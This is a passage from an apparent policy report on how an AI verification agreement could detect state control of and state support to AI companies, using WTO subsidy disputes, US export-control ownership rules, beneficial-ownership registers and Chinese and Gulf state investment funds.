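One of the three members who heard the appeal thought the definition a mistake that had grown "more confusing with each iteration". In a separate opinion, printed in the WTO's *United States* (2019), the member accepted that governmental authority is one way to recognise a public body, but not the only one. The member thought it should also be enough that the government can control the company, or its conduct, to convey financial value. If a state fund can replace C's directors but has never tried to, C would probably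 count as a public body under this test. Under the majority's approach, an investigator would need other evidence.

The Appellate Body held that China had not shown the American legal test to be wrong. It did not rule on China's complaints about the evidence on individual suppliers, because China had made them conditional on winning the legal point. The Office of the US Trade Representative's *Statement on WTO Appellate Report on China Countervailing Duties* (2019) therefore overstates the ruling when it says the report recognised that the United States had "proved" that China subsidises its economy through state-owned enterprises.

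The United States lost on other issues, notably the prices it had used to measure the benefit. In January 2022 an arbitrator allowed China to retaliate by up to $645 million a year, according to the Washington International Trade Association (WITA). The United States has not given up on control as a test for public bodies. In April 2024 its lawyers again objected to any rule that a company must always perform a governmental function to be a public body, according to USTR's *U.S. Oral Statement* (2024).

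### The rescue of Hynix

The private bank P is more like the banks in an older set of disputes over Hynix, a Korean maker of memory chips. Hynix nearly went bankrupt in 2000 and 2001. Its creditors, which included state-owned and private banks, lent it more money, gave it longer to repay and exchanged some of its debt for shares. The United States, the European Union and Japan each concluded that the Korean government was behind the rescue and put countervailing duties on Hynix's chips. Korea challenged all three at the WTO, in disputes DS296, DS299 and DS336.

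For the private creditors, the three importers had to show entrustment or direction. A government entrusts a private body by giving it responsibility for a task, and directs it by exercising authority over it with some degree of compulsion. The Appellate Body settled these meanings in the American case and added that merely encouraging a bank is not enough. It expected most cases to involve some form of threat or inducement, which could serve as evidence.

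The Commerce Department's evidence was largely circumstantial:

- The government had a policy of keeping Hynix alive.
- It held shares in many of the creditors and regulated all of them.
- Officials attended meetings about the rescue.
- The financial regulator had reportedly put pressure on a bank that was reluctant to take part.
- Regulators had relaxed limits on how much banks could lend to a single group of borrowers.

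Korea had a reasonable alternative explanation. A bank that has already lent a great deal to a failing company may lend it more because the bank would lose even more if the company went bankrupt. Citibank, an American bank, had joined in some of the lending, although a Citibank affiliate was advising Hynix.

The panel in the American case asked separately whether each item of evidence showed entrustment or direction, and decided that the evidence was insufficient. The Appellate Body reversed that decision in 2005. Because the Commerce Department had relied on the evidence as a whole, the panel had to review it that way too. An item that proves little alone may support an inference when combined with others. The Appellate Body did not itself decide whether Korea had directed the banks.

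In the European case, a panel accepted some of the EU's findings and rejected others. The Japanese case went to appeal in 2007, partly over a later restructuring of Hynix's debts. The panel had rejected Japan's finding of entrustment or direction because it found a flaw in Japan's reasoning that the creditors had behaved uncommercially. The Appellate Body held that the panel should have considered whether the remaining evidence was enough to support that finding.

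Arithmetic shows why this approach is right, although WTO panels do not put numbers on evidence. Suppose an investigator initially sees a 20 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that an official directed P's loan to C. The investigator then learns that an official attended the meeting at which P agreed to lend, that the regulator waived a lending limit, and that two foreign banks had refused C a similar loan. The first fact is three times as likely if an official directed the loan as if none did, and the other two are each twice as likely.

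The official's attendance alone raises the probability to 43 per cent, and either of the other two facts alone raises it to 33 per cent. A reviewer who considers each fact separately will dismiss all three. Together they multiply the odds by 3 × 2 × 2 = 12, which gives odds of 3 to 1, or a probability of 75 per cent.

The multiplication is valid only if the facts are independent. If the official came to the meeting to explain the waiver, the two facts count as one piece of evidence, so the odds rise only sixfold and the probability is 60 per cent. Ten newspaper articles that all rely on the same anonymous banker also count as one piece of evidence.

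### Support that crosses a border

The WTO's subsidy rules fit best when a government supports producers at home. Notario (2024), in *Transnational subsidies in the China-Egypt Suez Economic and Trade Cooperation Zone*, describes an arrangement in which the authorities of one country subsidise producers in another, who then export to the EU. The European Commission has tried to hold the second country responsible.

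The European Commission treated Chinese finance for Hengshi and Jushi, two Chinese-owned makers of glass-fibre products in Egypt, as an Egyptian subsidy. The companies operated in a special zone that China and Egypt had developed together. The EU's General Court approved the Commission's approach in March 2023, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *A subsidy granted by China can be attributed to Egypt* (2023) announced. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU Court Recognizes Transnational Subsidies Are Countervailable*, the judges decided only whether EU law allowed one country's subsidy to be attributed to another, and did not test whether the Commission had been right about Egypt on the facts.

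The companies lost their appeal in November 2024. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that, because of the Egyptian government's own conduct, Chinese contributions could count as subsidies granted by Egypt.

A WTO panel took a stricter view in October 2025 in DS616, a dispute about Indonesian stainless steel. Chinese state banks had lent to a steel group in an industrial park on Sulawesi, the group's Chinese shareholders had supplied loans and machinery, and a Chinese investment fund had bought shares. The European Commission found that Indonesia had made Chinese financial support a condition of access to its nickel ore. In a 2011 agreement, the two governments had also promised to encourage their financial institutions to give such projects priority. The Commission concluded that Indonesia had "induced" China to provide the support and had adopted it as its own. It relied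 on Article 11 of the International Law Commission's articles, the rule that made Iran responsible for the occupation of the US embassy.

The panel rejected this reasoning. The WTO's *European Union* (2025) explains that Article 1.1(a)(1) contains a closed list of what counts as a contribution by a government. The list includes a government that uses a private body as its proxy, but not one that persuades another government to pay. Agence Europe's *EU countervailing duty on certain Indonesian steel products not in order* reported that the panel asked the Commission to bring the duty into line with WTO rules or withdraw it.

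The panel's decision was narrow. It did not rule out other ways of attributing one state's support to another, and it left open whether a state can be responsible for support that it has adopted as its own. It also did not decide whether importing countries may impose duties to offset subsidies that China gives abroad. Indonesia did not rule out a direct WTO case against the Chinese contributions. Rubini (2026), in *WTO Panel Report, European Union — Countervailing and Anti-Dumping Duties on Stainless Steel*, thinks the panel made it possible to use the general rules of attribution to broaden WTO subsidy law.

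There is good reason for caution here, because almost every government courts foreign investors, and some of those investors are backed by state banks. In the foreign ministry's *Third party oral statement of Australia* (DFAT, 2024), Australian officials told the panel that most cross-border energy and infrastructure projects should not count as subsidies by the host country.

The chips that the shell company D rents abroad raise the same difficulty, but a drafter can avoid most of it. If B pays the rent, State A is providing the support, so a promise to disclose "its support" should cover B's payments wherever the money goes. An accuser should not need to blame the host country. But the host is the government that can ask questions at the site, so an agreement could separately require it to report any foreign state money it knows of in large data centres on its territory. The host could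 do that without accepting that the support is its own.

### A checklist for an AI company

The Chinese and Korean disputes suggest what an investigator should look for in an AI company, and also which facts to discount.

| Evidence | Counts for a lot | Counts for little |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A statute or charter gives the company a public task, or makes it follow state policy in choosing customers or projects | A general law lets the government command any company in an emergency |
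| Appointments | Officials choose or dismiss the chief executive | A retired official sits on the board |
| Party or security bodies inside the firm | A committee or liaison office must approve research plans or customers | A party branch exists, as in many ordinary firms |
| Policy plans | A plan gives this company a task, and the company reports its progress to a ministry | A plan calls AI a priority |
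| Uncommercial conduct | The company repeatedly makes deals that lose money and serve a state aim | The company loses money in a price war |
| Pressure over one deal | Officials threaten or reward the company over that deal | A minister urges business to support AI |

Evidence of pressure over one deal is mainly useful when investigating a private body like P, where the investigator has to explain a single transaction. The other evidence helps show what kind of company it is.

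Some of these facts are ambiguous until an investigator learns the details. Chinese companies with enough Communist Party members are expected to have a party branch, so having one hardly distinguishes one firm from another, though the branch's minutes might. OpenAI's appointment of Paul Nakasone, a former director of the US National Security Agency, to its board in 2024 is weak evidence of state control. It would be stronger evidence if the agency had the right to fill the seat.

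Before applying the checklist to C, an investigator has to decide what State A is accused of doing. If the complaint is that C received cheap loans, the investigator should examine the lender, B. Suppose State A's banking law tells B to lend in line with the national AI plan, and the cabinet appoints B's chief executive. B then looks much like the Chinese banks in DS379, and its cheap loan is state support. This is true even if C's founders are fully independent of the state, because the recipient's status is irrelevant.

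When C is the giver, it matters whether C is itself a public body. Suppose C normally charges $2 an hour for a chip but charges 20 laboratories $1. H's and B's stakes in C would not make it a public body by themselves. An investigator then finds that the AI plan names C as the national supplier of computing power, and that the ministry approves C's choice of chief executive and drew up the list of 20 laboratories. The founders reply that discounts attract customers. That is a good answer if other customers of the same size can get the same price. If only laboratories on the ministry's list can, C seems to be carrying out a government programme, and a finding that it is a public body would be fairly safe. Without the list and the ministry's approval of the chief executive, the case would probably fail, whatever the plan said about C.

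### Where trade law stops helping

If C is a public body, the subsidies agreement treats its loans and sales as State A's, but not its training runs. To hold State A responsible for a run that exceeds an agreed limit, an accuser must still meet the effective control test, unless the treaty has a clause that covers everyone on the state's territory. Negotiators could extend the trade rule by making each party responsible for everything its public bodies do. They should then expect the argument, which the EU's lawyers raised in DS437, that a company may be a public body in one line of business and not in another. An AI developer with both a defence contract and a consumer app would make that argument.

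Policy plans are also weaker evidence that a company acts for the state in AI than they were in steel. The US and Chinese governments both treat leadership in AI as a national goal, so nearly every large developer in either country serves a state aim in some sense. When the US government took its stake in Intel in 2025, it agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. Intel would probably count as private under the majority's test in DS437, but a rival could cite the stake, the subsidies and the official speeches to argue that it acts for the state. Negotiators would benefit from testing the checklist on their own companies before proposing it to others.

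Trade investigators also have leverage that arms inspectors lack, because exporters answer their questions to keep selling in their market. A wrong finding costs an exporter money, which a later review can partly put right, but a wrong accusation under an AI agreement might end the agreement. The WTO's procedure would be far too slow. DS437 lasted almost ten years from China's first complaint to the arbitrator's award, while C could train a model in a few weeks.

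## Trace who owns the company

An investigator could spend a year deciding whether cloud firm C acts for State A, but a chip seller with an order from C needs an answer before the shipping date. Officials who write rules for sellers and banks therefore tend to set aside the question of governmental authority and ask who owns the company, because anyone with the right documents can add up shares. The trade scholar David Gantz, quoted in Rice University's *Watch for trade deal's impact on state-owned businesses, says Baker Institute expert*, wrote that many observers prefer such bright-line rules to the WTO's vague test for a public body. However, a company's lawyers can also add up the shares and rearrange them until the total falls below the threshold.

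### From names to percentages

The simplest way to decide which companies a rule covers is to list them by name. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that it considers a risk to American security or foreign policy, and exporters need a licence to sell them controlled goods. Until September 2025, a listing covered a company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries, unless officials listed those too. A listed company could therefore set up a new subsidiary and keep buying through it until officials noticed and listed it.

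In *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) switched to a percentage threshold. Its Affiliates Rule automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed organisations held 50 per cent or more, alone or together, directly or through other firms. The Treasury Department had long used the same threshold for financial sanctions, so many exporters already knew how to apply it. A significant minority stake or shared directors counted only as a "red flag", a sign that the exporter should investigate further.

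Secrecy about ownership worked against the buyer, because an exporter who knew that a listed organisation owned part of a company, but could not find out how much, had to determine the share, apply for a licence or find an exemption before shipping. Exporters were liable even for honest mistakes. The rule might still have missed the shell company D, because a seller who looked into D and found only an unfamiliar name would have had no listed owner to investigate.

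BIS expected the change to the Entity List to bring only 170 more licence applications a year. Much of the cost came from checking buyers who turned out not to need a licence, because the government's published list no longer named every company it restricted. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, points out that the rule covered a listed company's subsidiaries but not its parents. If a rival government listed C alone, the rule would cover D but not H, F or B.

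### A rule that became a bargaining chip

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and lasted six weeks. On 30 October, after trade talks with China, the United States announced that it would suspend the rule for a year, and BIS did so on 10 November. In return, China suspended its new export controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. The lawyers Egan, Fisch and colleagues note in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that the suspension covered affiliates of listed organisations everywhere, although the deal was only with China.

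The rule was due to return on 10 November 2026. A few days earlier, BIS filed its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which kept the rule on hold until 10 January 2027. According to Kharon, Treasury Secretary Bessent had signalled the extension in September, while the US and China were working on a wider deal. China extended its pause on six sets of export controls to the same date, according to Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026). Two weeks later it extended a pause on some controls over dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026). At the start of December, exporters could not know whether the Affiliates Rule would return in January.

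China was willing to give something in return for the suspension, which suggests that the rule threatened real purchases. But both governments were trading several measures at once, so this does not show how large those purchases were. The governments' decisions did not depend on whether the rule identified the right companies. BIS extended the suspension without considering the public comments on the rule, and left them for later rulemaking.

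During the pause, BIS could still act against a subsidiary that served as a front or shell for a listed company. But officials again had to prove the subsidiary's purpose, instead of just showing the percentage owned. The pause also gave listed companies 14 months to cut their stakes in subsidiaries to 49 per cent or transfer shares to friendly owners.

An ownership test in one government's export regulations is a poor foundation for a verification agreement, because that government can give it up in a negotiation or reinstate it without asking its partner. Negotiators could instead write the test into the agreement's definitions and bar either government from suspending it over a tariff dispute. A government might still fail to apply the test, but its partner could then call that a breach.

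### Control without a majority of the shares

Trade negotiators have written fuller definitions of a state-owned company. The CPTPP, a trade agreement whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and Britain, covers a company if the government directly owns more than half its shares, controls more than half its votes through ownership interests, or can appoint most of its board. The clause on shares, as it appears in Global Affairs Canada's *Consolidated TPP Text*, does not cover C, because F, H and B stand between State A and C and State A therefore owns no shares in C directly. The clause on votes does not contain the word "directly" and would arguably cover C, since State A can decide how H and B vote.

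The United States, Mexico and Canada closed this gap in the USMCA, which took effect in 2020. Its definition of a state-owned enterprise, given in the International Trade Administration's *State-Owned Enterprises and Designated Monopolies* (2023), covers shares that a government owns "directly or indirectly". It also covers a company that a government controls through a minority stake, meaning that the government can determine or direct important matters such as major spending, share issues or a merger. Ordinary protections for minority shareholders do not count as control.

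Suppose B sold its 15 per cent of C and H kept its 45 per cent. If C could not merge with another company without H's consent, that would be a normal protection for a minority shareholder. If H also had to approve every large chip purchase, C might well be under state control. Finding out requires reading the shareholders' agreement, so the clause loses much of the speed that makes ownership tests attractive. It is still useful as a backup against governments that keep their stakes at 49 per cent.

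The power to appoint the board is easier to check, since the company's own rules usually set it out. Checking it identifies a government that holds few shares but chooses the directors. However, State A could easily avoid this test by letting C's founders appoint four of the seven directors and privately telling them whom it would like.

Both trade agreements cover only companies "principally engaged in commercial activities", and the USMCA excludes a company's non-profit and cost-recovery activities, so a state-funded laboratory that gives its models away would not be covered. The CPTPP also exempts sovereign wealth funds from most of its rules if they endorse a voluntary code of conduct, the Santiago Principles, which F might do. These limits make sense in agreements about fair competition, but an AI agreement should not copy them.

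Another approach is to check where the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, has its headquarters. American chip controls have used this test since 2023. It ignores state ownership. D's ultimate parent is C, which has its headquarters in State A, so the test covers D even if C is entirely private. That suits a limit on computing, but it cannot show whether a loan to C is state support. C's founders could also change the result by putting a new holding company, headquartered in a third country, above C, without moving any engineers.

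### Sixty per cent or forty-two

State A's share of C depends on how the rule counts ownership through a chain of companies. F owns 60 per cent of H, and H owns 45 per cent of C. Under the USMCA and the Affiliates Rule, a majority owner is treated as holding all the shares its company holds, so H's full 45 per cent counts towards State A's share. Adding B's 15 per cent gives 60 per cent, so the rule covers C.

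BIS published an example that works in the same way. Two listed companies own 35 and 15 per cent of a third company, which owns 50 per cent of a fourth company. The two stakes add up to 50 per cent, so the third company is restricted, and so is the fourth, even though the listed companies indirectly own only a quarter of it.

The alternative is to multiply the shares down the chain. F owns 60 per cent of H, which owns 45 per cent of C, so F's share of C is 27 per cent. Adding B's 15 per cent gives State A 42 per cent, so C, with the same shareholders, now falls outside a 50 per cent rule.

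| Test | Result for C |
|---|---|
| List of names | Inside only if someone has listed it |
| More than half the shares, held directly (CPTPP) | 0 per cent, outside |
| Majority-owned firms count wholly (USMCA, Affiliates Rule) | 60 per cent, inside |
| Shares multiplied down the chain | 42 per cent, outside |
| Power to appoint most of the board | Depends on the agreement between shareholders |
| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Inside, whoever owns the shares |

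Multiplying the stakes along the chain shows that State A would receive 42 per cent of C's profits if C and H paid out all their profits. But F's majority in H lets it decide how H votes all its shares, so State A can in practice direct 60 per cent of the votes in C. A commitment about what C does should therefore attribute all of a majority-owned firm's votes to its owner. Otherwise a state could hide its control by adding layers. A state with 51 per cent at each of four levels would control every company in the chain, but multiplication would put its share of the last one at under 7 per cent.

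Counting wholly has its own weakness, because a small sale can change the result sharply. If F sold 11 per cent of H and kept 49, H would no longer count, and State A's share of C would drop from 60 per cent to B's 15 per cent. The multiplied figure would fall only from 42 to 37 per cent. A drafter can reduce this problem by applying the USMCA's clause on minority control whenever a state's combined stake is above 25 per cent on either method. BIS itself asked for comments on whether the 50 per cent threshold was too high.

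### Owners whose names do not appear

All this arithmetic assumes that the listed shareholders are the real owners. If F sold those shares in H to a businessman who had agreed to vote as F wished, the documents would show a private sale. He would be a nominee, a person who holds shares or a directorship for someone else. Layered funds can also hide the owner. State A's fund can invest in a private fund that invests in another, and C's list of shareholders will show only the last. If a company is registered abroad, officials there may never have collected the owner's name, or may not share it.

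States have used shell companies to evade sanctions. In 2009, officials in Bangkok found North Korean weapons bound for Iran on a plane leased by a New Zealand shell company, and no record showed who controlled the company. Iran used shell companies in Germany, Malta and Cyprus to hide its ownership of oil tankers.

The Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international rules against money laundering, requires countries to ensure that the authorities can find a company's real owner. In practice this depends heavily on the agents who set up companies for customers. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how hard it is to buy an untraceable company from these agents. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents they would need.

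The researchers randomly assigned which version of the email each recipient got. Some versions presented the sender as a customer in a low-risk country, and others hinted at corruption or terrorism. A few mentioned the legal requirements or offered to pay extra for secrecy. Because the assignment was random, the researchers could attribute differences in the replies to the wording.

Of the agents who replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification and 22 per cent asked for none. Reminding agents of the rules made no difference, even when the email mentioned penalties. An offer of extra money made them much less likely to ask for certified documents, and one agent offered anonymity to a customer with a terrorist profile "for an extra $25". Agents in tax havens followed the rules better than those in rich countries. A customer would have had to approach more than 25 agents in the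 havens to get an offer of an untraceable company, compared with about 10 in the rich countries. Most American agents did not reply, but over 40 per cent of those who did would have set up a company without identification.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared the project's two rounds and found no improvement in the second, which ran in 2020 and 2021.

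| Outcome, as a share of all approaches | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified identification required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Uncertified identification required | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No identification required | 8.7% | 10% |

The researchers warn that the two groups of agents differed and that the changes may be too small to mean much. The rise in refusals is mildly encouraging. But although governments had tightened their laws considerably in the meantime, the average number of approaches needed to find a willing agent fell from 11 to 10. If each approach has an independent one-in-ten chance of success, a buyer who writes to 22 agents has a 90 per cent chance of at least one offer.

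The experiment measured offers made by email, and some agents might have asked for a passport before completing the sale. But a state has resources that an unknown consultant lacks, such as loyal citizens with genuine passports who will act as nominees. Putting pressure on agents is still worthwhile, because in several countries that regulate them, agents in the first round almost always asked for documents.

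### What registers of owners have achieved

Governments have also tried to collect owners' names in registers of beneficial owners, which record the people who ultimately own or control each company rather than the firms or nominees listed as its shareholders. Britain has had a public register since 2016. It covers people with more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes, the power to appoint or remove directors, or other influence over key decisions, according to Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026).

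For years nobody checked the entries in the UK company register, and Findley and colleagues found one for a Mr Jesus Christ who lived in "Heaven". On 18 November 2025 Companies House, which runs the register, began requiring directors and controlling owners to prove their identity. By 11 November 2026, 88.1 per cent of companies had met the requirements and 11.4 per cent were on a route to compliance or enforcement, according to Salvador's *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (2026). Officials had verified over 12 million appointments, according to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026), and the checks led to 75,000 corrections of personal data. The Insolvency Service brought the first prosecutions in September 2026, as it announced in *Directors warned to verify identities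 with Companies House* (2026).

Identity checks are a quick improvement on an honour system and should get rid of invented people. They prove less about ownership, because a nominee with a genuine passport passes the check without showing whose money bought the shares.

Registers of this kind also work poorly for state ownership, because they are designed to record a person at the top of the chain. British law lets a company name a government as its controller, but a register that accepts only people may show a fund's chief executive or nobody. The 25 per cent threshold can also hide state ownership. If four state funds each held 24 per cent of C, the state would own 96 per cent, but none of the funds would appear unless the rules added their stakes together.

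The European Union required its members to set up registers of companies' beneficial owners in 2015 and later opened them to the public. *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026), by Transparency International EU, gives examples of what this achieved. In 2018 the organisation's Czech branch used Slovakia's public register to show that the Czech prime minister was the sole beneficiary of a large agricultural company. In 2020, the year after Luxembourg opened its register, more companies deregistered there than registered, for the first time. Some owners presumably closed their companies to avoid being named, though the figures alone cannot prove it.

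In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against general public access to registers of company owners because it interfered too much with the owners' privacy. Allioui (2026), in *The interplay between corporate transparency and personal data protection*, calls the judgment a serious setback for the fight against money laundering. A 2024 directive replaced open access with access for people who can show a legitimate interest, such as journalists and campaigners who investigate money laundering. Many governments have been slow to provide even that. Abbott Pugh (2026), in *Two months on*, reports that on 25 September 2026 the European Commission sent formal letters to 18 member states that had missed deadlines for the new access rules or had not reported what they had done.

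The court went further in a Latvian case that month. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026) held that a country may not put the personal data of all shareholders in public companies online without conditions. Latvia's constitutional court had listed sanctions and the financing of weapons proliferation among the reasons for publishing, but these did not justify it. Foreign inspectors should therefore not count on finding this data on a public website in Europe, and an AI agreement would have to name them as entitled to access. But both rulings protect people's privacy, and a government's shareholding is not personal data, so the same reasoning would not stop a country from publishing every stake that a state fund or state bank holds.

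The United States has moved further away from collecting owners' names. Congress passed a law against anonymous shell companies in January 2021, and from January 2024 tens of millions of companies had to report their owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). An interim rule in March 2025 exempted companies formed in the United States, and FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026. It also announced that it would delete the information American owners had already reported. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) explains that only certain foreign companies registered to do business in a US state must still report, and only their foreign owners.

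Perversely, D would have to name its foreign owners if it registered in Delaware as a foreign company, but C's agents would report nothing if they formed a new Delaware company instead. Once FinCEN deletes the old records, a later agreement cannot recover them. Opinion in Britain has gone the other way. *The Role of Beneficial Ownership Transparency in the Hard Power Era*, from the defence think tank RUSI, argues that ownership transparency should become a national security capability.

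An AI agreement can avoid some of these problems by asking states to declare their own holdings. The CPTPP and several other trade agreements require governments to notify one another of their state-owned companies. The OECD, which advises mostly rich countries on economic policy, considers this particularly useful where complex structures hide how much a government owns, but adds that the companies covered depend on how the agreement defines a state company. If State A had to declare every company in which its combined stake was above 25 per cent, counting in full any stake held by a firm it majority-owns, it would have to list C. If it left C out, a rival could prove the breach from share records.

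D would still be missing if State A did not know about it, so the agreement should also require each declared company to report its own subsidiaries and any foreign firm whose chips it uses. C would then have to name D or file a false report, which State A would be responsible for penalising.

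## Find state money in funds and company accounts

If State A declares its stake in cloud firm C, other governments still don't know whether the state gave C anything a private investor would have refused. State bank B may have lent to C at the market rate, and state fund F may have demanded an ordinary return. Whether A has kept a promise to limit or disclose state support depends on those terms, so an inspector has to find the payments and compare the terms of each with what private lenders and investors would have required.

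### How state money moves through a fund

A state investment fund usually works like a private one. Investors put in capital but do not run the fund. A manager buys shares in companies, and after some years the fund sells the shares and returns the money to investors. In October 2025, for example, the agency that supervises China's central state companies started a fund for strategic industries. China Reform Holdings, a state company, manages the fund and planned to supply about 15 billion yuan of its 51 billion yuan ($7.2 billion) in capital. According to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Oct. 31)* (2025), the fund has five years to invest, extendable by up to two, and then eight years to manage what it has bought.

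China's best-known state fund, the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund (usually called the Big Fund), invests in chipmaking. It has raised money in three phases, and ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* gives the size of each.

| Fund | Started | Size in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, phase I | 2014 | 138.7 billion |
| Big Fund, phase II | 2019 | 204 billion |
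| Big Fund, phase III | 2024 | 344 billion ($47.5 billion) |
| National AI fund | 2025 | 60 billion, all from phase III |
| Fund of the central state companies | 2025 | 51 billion |
| Shanghai's latest 17 sub-funds | 2026 | 22.89 billion, of which 4.71 billion from the city's funds |

Phase III of China's Big Fund has 19 shareholders. The largest stakes named in TechNode's *China's Big Fund registers new chip company with $47.5 billion capital* (2024) are the finance ministry's 17.4 per cent and the 10.5 per cent held by China Development Bank's investment arm. No shareholder holds a majority, so an investigator has to add up the state bodies' stakes to see the state's control.

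Phase III then became the only investor in the national AI fund, as Zhangxinyue (2025) reported on the Chinese business site TMTPost. A separate company, Guozhi Investment, manages that fund. The AI fund's 60 billion yuan is already part of phase III's 344 billion, so adding the two figures would count the same money twice.

Chinese cities and provinces run smaller "guidance funds", which put public money into sub-funds, often under private managers, to attract other investors. Shanghai selected 17 sub-funds in January 2026, including six for AI and four for chips, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). The city's funds supply about a fifth of the capital, so the sub-funds look mostly private.

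Private-equity funds may not be privately owned, because "private equity" describes only a fund's legal form. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the committed capital that one data firm tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021 (Chen, 2026, *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*). China Life, a state-controlled insurer, plans to put 4.999 billion yuan into a 5 billion yuan private-equity chip fund (Li, 2026, *China Life commits US$700M to semiconductor fund under Beijing's patient capital strategy*).

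Investors can also pool their money in a new company or partnership that buys the shares for all of them. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, raised nearly $16 billion in October 2026, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reported that powerful state-backed institutions took part. By 20 November DeepSeek had still not published the details, but China's company register listed the investors in Hangzhou Chengyan Enterprise Management Consulting, the partnership through which they had bought in. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* names among them the private companies Tencent and Contemporary Amperex Technology and the state telecom firms China Mobile and China Telecom. An inspector could have found the state's money in a public record, but only by looking up the partnership as well as DeepSeek.

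State investment is often public. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported in May 2026 that funds linked to Beijing and Shanghai had invested in Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi chatbot. Disclosure is less useful when the state's stake is split among several funds. Phases I and II of the state-backed Big Fund hold 11.97 and 11.38 per cent of the memory-chip maker YMTC, according to TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026). Together they hold 23.35 per cent, just below the 25 per cent at which many ownership rules begin to apply.

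A fund's sales of its stakes deserve as much attention as its purchases. *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout* (Cao, 2026) reports that in June 2026 SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, bought the 49 per cent of a Beijing subsidiary that it did not own. SMIC paid the five sellers, including the Big Fund, with 547 million new shares worth 40.6 billion yuan, which made the Big Fund its third-largest shareholder. Sellers can support a buyer through the price of such a swap even though no cash changes hands. If the 49 per cent had been worth 50 billion yuan, the sellers would in effect have given SMIC 9.4 billion. Cao reports nothing to suggest that they did, but an inspector would need the valuation to rule it out.

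The Gulf funds' investments are easier to see because they are mostly in American companies, alongside private investors. MGX, which Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 founded in 2024, has bought shares in OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Qatar's sovereign fund has invested in xAI and Anthropic. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which had roughly $900 billion of assets at the end of 2024, owns the AI company Humain. It also holds about 17 per cent of Kingdom Holding, a Saudi investment company that has invested in xAI.

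### When the money counts as support

The WTO's subsidies agreement judges finance by what the recipient would have had to pay elsewhere. A government loan gives a benefit if it costs the company less than a comparable commercial loan that the company could actually have obtained. A share purchase gives a benefit if private investors would not normally have made it. In both cases, support equals the market price of the finance minus the price the company pays:

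support per year = amount × (market rate − rate paid)

Suppose B lends C $1 billion at 3 per cent when comparable firms pay 7 per cent. The support is 4 per cent of $1 billion, or $40 million a year. H also buys $500 million of new shares in C, which return 2 per cent a year when investors require 10 per cent. That adds another $40 million, so C gets $80 million of support a year from $1.5 billion of state finance. State A could truthfully publish either figure, so an agreement has to specify which one to report. The $1.5 billion is the better choice for a first disclosure because reporting it doesn't require agreement on a market rate.

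Most of the argument will be over the market rate, and each side will be able to find a bank analyst who supports its figure. The support in the loan falls to $20 million if State A shows that firms like C can borrow at 5 per cent, and rises to $60 million if a rival shows that a cloud firm with C's debts would pay 9 per cent.

Shares are even harder to judge than loans, because a lender fixes the interest in advance, while a shareholder learns the return only later. C's 2 per cent return may mean that the state never cared about profit, or that C had two bad years. Young AI companies often pay their shareholders nothing for a long time, and private investors still compete to buy shares in them. The low return is therefore only a reason to examine what H could have expected when it bought the shares.

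The best evidence is the price an independent investor paid for the same shares at the same time. Suppose H paid $10 each for 50 million shares while a private pension fund paid $8. H overpaid by $100 million, and that is the amount of support, whatever C earns later. An investigator would use this figure instead of the $40 million a year, not add the two. If both paid $10 and got the same rights, H made an ordinary investment, even if C later goes bankrupt.

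By this standard, most of the Gulf stakes look ordinary. A private American investor, Thrive Capital, led the 2024 round in which MGX bought OpenAI shares, so the price did not depend on Abu Dhabi. The purchase might still be part of a wider bargain over data centres or chip exports, which the share price would not reveal. In China it is hard to find an independent investor for comparison, and a matching price from another state fund is very weak evidence. DeepSeek's round is easier to judge than most because Tencent also invested, provided that everyone bought on the same terms.

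The American government's stake in Intel reduced the company's state support. In August 2025 Washington agreed to buy 433.3 million shares, just under 10 per cent of the company, at $20.47 each. Intel had closed at $24.80 that day, so the government paid about $1.9 billion less than the market price, and the purchase by itself gave Intel no support. The $8.9 billion came from grants and a defence programme that officials had already awarded to Intel, so the company gave up shares for money it had expected to receive mostly for nothing. The formula does not capture the possibility that lenders may now assume Washington would rescue Intel, and may charge it less interest.

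### What the OECD finds in company accounts

The formula needs data that governments rarely supply. The share of WTO members that filed no subsidy notification rose from 23 per cent in 1995 to 70 per cent in 2025, according to the OECD. Its economists therefore start with the accounts of the companies that receive the money.

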